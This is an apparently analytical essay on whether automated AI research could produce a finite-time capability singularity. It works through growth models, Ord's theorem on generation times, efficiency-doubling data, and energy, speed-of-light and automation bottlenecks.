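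Like the time between failures in Ord's reliability example, a time horizon can become infinite without any underlying quantity becoming infinite. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of 16-hour tasks. METR's formula then puts its 50% horizon at about 1,800 hours. If its success rate on the 16-hour tasks rises to 85%, the horizon increases to more than 500,000 hours. At 90%, success no longer falls with task length, so the horizon is infinite, although the model still fails one task in ten. Estimates beyond the longest task are fragile because small changes in measured success rates can change them greatly.

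Ord compares this kind of infinity to a "coordinate singularity" in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates, unlike the infinity at the centre, which remained when they changed coordinates. Similarly, a model with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in the suite at any length, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another model might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

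If a quantity reaches infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord points out that this makes the test for a singularity less dependent on units than the test for super-exponential growth. A double exponential, for example, grows super-exponentially, but its logarithm grows only exponentially. However, a change of scale can preserve a singularity only if both measures are unbounded, and a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

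## Whether automated research could lead to an accumulation point

A time horizon can become infinite purely because of how researchers measure it, but AI could also make research itself accelerate, because better AI systems can help build their successors. In Kremer's model, better technology supported a larger population, which in turn produced more technology. This loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI systems that do research could restore it, because a company with spare computing power can copy them at once, while a child takes more than twenty years to become a researcher.

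### How better software adds researchers

Jones's equation for technology, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), leaves open where the researchers L come from. Recent models of AI research, as Ord explains, assume that AI does research as well as people do, and let A stand for the efficiency of its software. If C is the available computing power, the workforce is L = C·A, because software that needs half as much computing power lets a data centre run twice as many artificial researchers. Substituting for L gives

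dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the hyperbolic law with B = λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through the extra researchers, and divides it by 2^β because ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller, with each doubling taking longer than the last.

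The condition for hyperbolic growth was easier to meet in Kremer's model, where a 1% improvement in technology fed about 3% more people, so 3λ had to exceed β. With automated research, a 1% improvement adds only 1% more researchers, so λ itself must exceed β. The β/λ of about 3.1 calculated earlier from American research would be far too high, so the case for an explosion depends on software being easier to improve than technology in general.

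Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that it probably is. They ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Their evidence is the rate at which software has reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance:

| Field | What became more efficient | Time for efficiency to double |
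|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–17 | running the system | 15 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–19 | training | 16 months |
| Translation | training | 4 or 6 months |
| Go | training | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game | training | 25 days |
| Atari games | use of training data | 10 to 18 months |
| Language models, 2012–23 | training | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Language models since late 2021 | cost of running | 3.6 months |

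Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models and estimate that efficiency has doubled about every six months. In the semi-endogenous formula, when growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of the research workforce. The ratio is therefore above 1 if the number of researchers took longer than six months to double. Eth and Davidson think it probably did, and conclude that software progress alone could keep accelerating.

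The estimate is shaky, partly because the last figure in the table includes the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins, though Eth and Davidson attribute most of it to software. They also report that nearly half of all classes of algorithm, inside and outside AI, have barely improved in decades. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models misspecified.

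Another problem is that all these data come from a period when people did most of the research. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) illustrates this with a model in which AI performance, A, grows exponentially while human engineers of fixed ability improve it. Once AI matches the engineers, it improves itself, and dA/dt becomes proportional to A². If performance had been doubling every 18 months, it would then reach infinity in 2.2 years. But if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, there is no singularity. Growth is the same in both versions until AI takes over the engineering, so earlier data could not distinguish them.

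### Large speed-ups with or without a singularity

Full automation would also give research a one-time boost. Eth and Davidson expect that companies could soon run orders of magnitude more artificial researchers than there are leading human researchers. The next table is based on a hundredfold increase in the workforce, an initial doubling time of six months, and computing power that stays fixed after the increase.

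| λ | β | First doubling | First ten doublings | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 12 days | 2.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 12 days | 3.8 months | never |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 12 days | 5.3 months | never |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 3.5 months | 2.7 years | 21 years |

In the first three rows, efficiency rises a thousandfold within six months, although only the first row has a singularity. The size of the initial push would matter more to people living through it than whether λ was slightly above or below β. Ord makes a similar point about a simple tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year without changing the shape of the curve.

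The first and last rows have the same λ/β of 1.2, so a comparison of past growth rates can't distinguish them. They differ in how much extra researchers help when working at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference from past growth and raises this difficulty. A low λ still allows a singularity if β is lower still, but here it lengthens the wait from months to two decades. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* accordingly models the initial speed-up, the returns to research, the limits on parallel work and the distance to software's ultimate limits separately.

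### Chips and money as further loops

Computing power wouldn't stay fixed, because AI could also design better chips and its earnings could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In this model, automation can offset diminishing returns through two feedback loops that reinforce each other, a technological one between fields and an economic one in which higher output finances more research.

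A case with two fields shows why the combination matters. Suppose the AI workforce is proportional to software efficiency times chip efficiency, and a fixed share of it works on each. The difficulty exponents are β1 for software and β2 for chips. Growth then explodes if

λ/β1 + λ/β2 > 1

If each ratio is 0.6, software alone would slow down and so would chips, but together they reach 1.2 and accelerate.

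Chips seem to do better than software on this test. The 18-fold rise since the early 1970s that Bloom and colleagues found in the researchers needed to double chip density is a little over four doublings of the workforce. Density itself doubled about twenty times in that period, so λ/β is around 5. That leaves the chip loop well above the threshold. (Part of the progress came from more expensive factories, so the true figure is probably lower.)

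Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are based on judgement. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, because they require new equipment and factories.

### Solomonoff's self-improving computers

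Ray Solomonoff worked out a loop between machines and money long before these papers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1 when machines begin to join the community in earnest. His equations are

dc/dt = R·x

d(log x)/dt = a·c

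R is yearly spending on machines, and R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, so a is 0.693/4, or 0.173. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

dc/dt = R + a·(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with B = 1. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing gets cheaper while the money accumulates.

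Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. At that price, ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion, falling to $100 million by 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, his equations would reach infinity in about 2036. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, but he thought a hundredfold increase in those 11 years very likely.

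Ord's simplified version leaves out money. Once machines match the productivity of the human research community, they double the research workforce, so the next doubling of computing speed takes two years instead of four. From then on machines do the research, and each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next one. The doublings therefore take 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, for a total of four years.

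The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed doesn't have to double with each generation for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first and the first takes two years, the generations take 2·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) years, or about 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

Neither Solomonoff's equations nor Ord's series allows for ideas getting harder to find. This omission may matter little for chips, given the ratio of about 5. A more serious problem is the assumption that faster thinking shortens every step of making a computer, including the physical ones.

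### Ord's theorem on generation times

Ord's 2026 paper examines that assumption. A differential equation lets each improvement feed back instantly, but actual AI systems improve in rounds. Someone has to find a better method, train a new system with it and put that system to work before the next round can begin. Let T_n be the generation time of round n, and let ΔA_n be the finite amount that the round adds to capability. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

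- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … has a finite total, and
- ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grows without limit.

If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and their finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, capability never passes it, however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains don't, all the rounds finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level before that date.

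Large gains can't produce a singularity if the rounds take too long. Ord compares two loops; suppose that the first round of each takes a year. In the first loop, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n units of capability. This loop meets both conditions for a singularity, because the times add up to about 100.6 years while the gains have no limit. A year before its end, it has gained only about 461 units. In the second loop, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, at 25 months, it has 620 digits. But there is no singularity, because the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … have no finite total.

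The difference can be hard to see from doubling times. Suppose every round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Capability is finite at every date, because only two rounds fit into a year. Yet the average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, which resembles Solomonoff's series. In that series, the doubling time halves after every doubling, whereas here it halves after every six-month round.

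Among differential equations, growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is a narrow special case. Ord concludes that it becomes the normal case once feedback takes time. This seems right for any feedback loop that involves physical work. Eth and Davidson reply to the worry about training times that better algorithms have shortened training before and could keep doing so. That could make each round of feedback much shorter, but a singularity requires the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero.

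### From human speed to machine speed to saturation

Ord estimates that a round of improvement takes decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology, months for better training methods and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower rounds also make progress.

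If each round of research raises capability by a constant percentage and rounds have a minimum length, an explosion goes through four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds approach their minimum length, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, capability nears a ceiling and growth slows.

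Suppose each round of automated research raises capability by 20%. The first round takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without that minimum, the rounds would accumulate at month 60 and capability would become infinite. With it, the first 17 rounds take about 50 months and raise capability 22-fold. Capability then grows by 20% a month, reaching about 137 times its starting level at month 60. A hyperbola could therefore fit the first four years well but wrongly predict infinite capability at the end of the fifth.

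Sandberg describes an economic model by Hanson in which machines can replace human workers. The economy in the model grows at least ten times as fast as today's and doubles in months, partly because factories can build machines to order while people take years to grow up. Hanson gets this result without assuming that technological progress speeds up. Such growth resembles one of Hanson's growth modes more than an accumulation point.

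### Tasks that resist automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks which are hard to improve can hold back growth even when everything else advances rapidly. If AI does 90% of the work in a research project instantly and people still need their usual time for the other 10%, the project takes a tenth as long, and a faster AI would not shorten it further.

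Eth and Davidson avoid this objection by starting from AI that can do every research task. Under this assumption, tasks that are hard to automate delay the start of the loop but don't weaken it afterwards. This is consistent, but much of the uncertainty then lies in the starting assumption. If automation is gradual and the share of work that needs people halves every year, the greatest possible speed-up doubles every year. This allows double exponential growth, which remains finite at every date. An accumulation point requires the share that needs people to reach zero, or to fall towards zero fast enough.

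### Limited computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a larger workforce has to share it. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

The reply helps less than it seems to. Suppose people and experiments contribute equally to research. If algorithms don't reduce the computing power that experiments need, a fixed stock of chips halves the benefit of extra artificial researchers. The loop then explodes only if software efficiency used to grow faster than the research workforce and computing power combined. If algorithms reduce that need, they also did so in the past, so past researchers could run more experiments than a count of their chips suggests. Allowing for this lowers the estimate of λ/β, and the condition for an explosion is exactly the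 same.

If efficiency doubled twice a year and the workforce once, the loop therefore passes the test only if computing power took longer than a year to double. Eth and Davidson's test, which counts only researchers, is much easier to pass. The stricter test gives people and experiments equal weight, but nobody knows the right weights. Giving equally skilled teams the same problem and very different amounts of computing power could help to estimate them.

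### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus, who compiled the long record of computing costs, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He used "singularity" to mean a sharp acceleration of growth, not an infinity. The outcome in his model depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, cheaper computing should make up a growing share of the economy and raise growth. Otherwise, people spend a shrinking share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and the other inputs limit growth.

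Kendiukhov reports that Nordhaus's tests mostly indicated that a singularity was not near, but objects that Nordhaus did not distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a date from growth that only keeps accelerating. For forecasting, a bigger limitation is that the data predate today's AI systems. Later growth figures wouldn't obviously change the result, since the additive pattern in American productivity implies that the growth rate fell up to 2022.

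Such tests are good at detecting an acceleration that has already spread through the economy, but poor at detecting a feedback loop inside a few AI companies, whose research could become many times faster before the change appeared in national statistics. Nordhaus's result is therefore evidence against the idea that the whole economy was already on a path to a singularity, but it gives little basis for predicting what full automation of research would do.

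### Physical limits on energy and speed

Physics rules out an actual infinity, but the physical limits are far above current technology. Sandberg cites a limit on information storage, the Bekenstein bound, which allows about 10^43 bits in a system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre. A one-terabyte drive would have to double its capacity about 100 times to reach that limit.

The speed of light would stop Solomonoff's series much sooner. Its 56th doubling would have to take less time than light needs to cross a metre, so a machine a metre across could not pass a signal from one end to the other in that time. When each round of a loop is shorter than the last, the minimum time needed to produce a new generation can become a constraint long before any limit on capability does.

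Energy sets another limit. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a data centre using a gigawatt can't erase more than about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second, however good its chips are. Once chips reach that limit, ordinary computing can grow only with the power supply. Ord notes that the Sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy. Growing from the energy of one star to that of all of them would take fewer than 38 doublings, but reaching those stars would take tens of thousands of years even at the speed of light.

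Practical limits could end an explosion well before it reached the limits set by physics. Ord lists the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data, and adds that progress might stall because of some flaw in the system that started the loop.

### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on automation. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need outside confirmation.

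Even so, the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is unsurprising, because tasks that have not been sped up limit the overall gain. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A twofold speed-up requires cutting the total time by half, and a tenfold speed-up requires cutting it by 90%. A modest speed-up today is weak evidence against a large one later, because most of the gain comes when the last few tasks no longer take time.

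The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. The Epoch index has also risen at a roughly steady pace since 2024. If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, some of these measures should be accelerating, unless ideas were getting harder to find at about the same rate.

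Neither the automation index nor the capability trends measure λ or β. Companies have been adding staff, chips and AI assistance at the same time, so steady progress could come from strong feedback and fast-rising difficulty, or from weak feedback and more spending. Generation times would be easier to observe. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long they take to train each new generation of models, which would show whether the rounds are getting shorter and where they stop.
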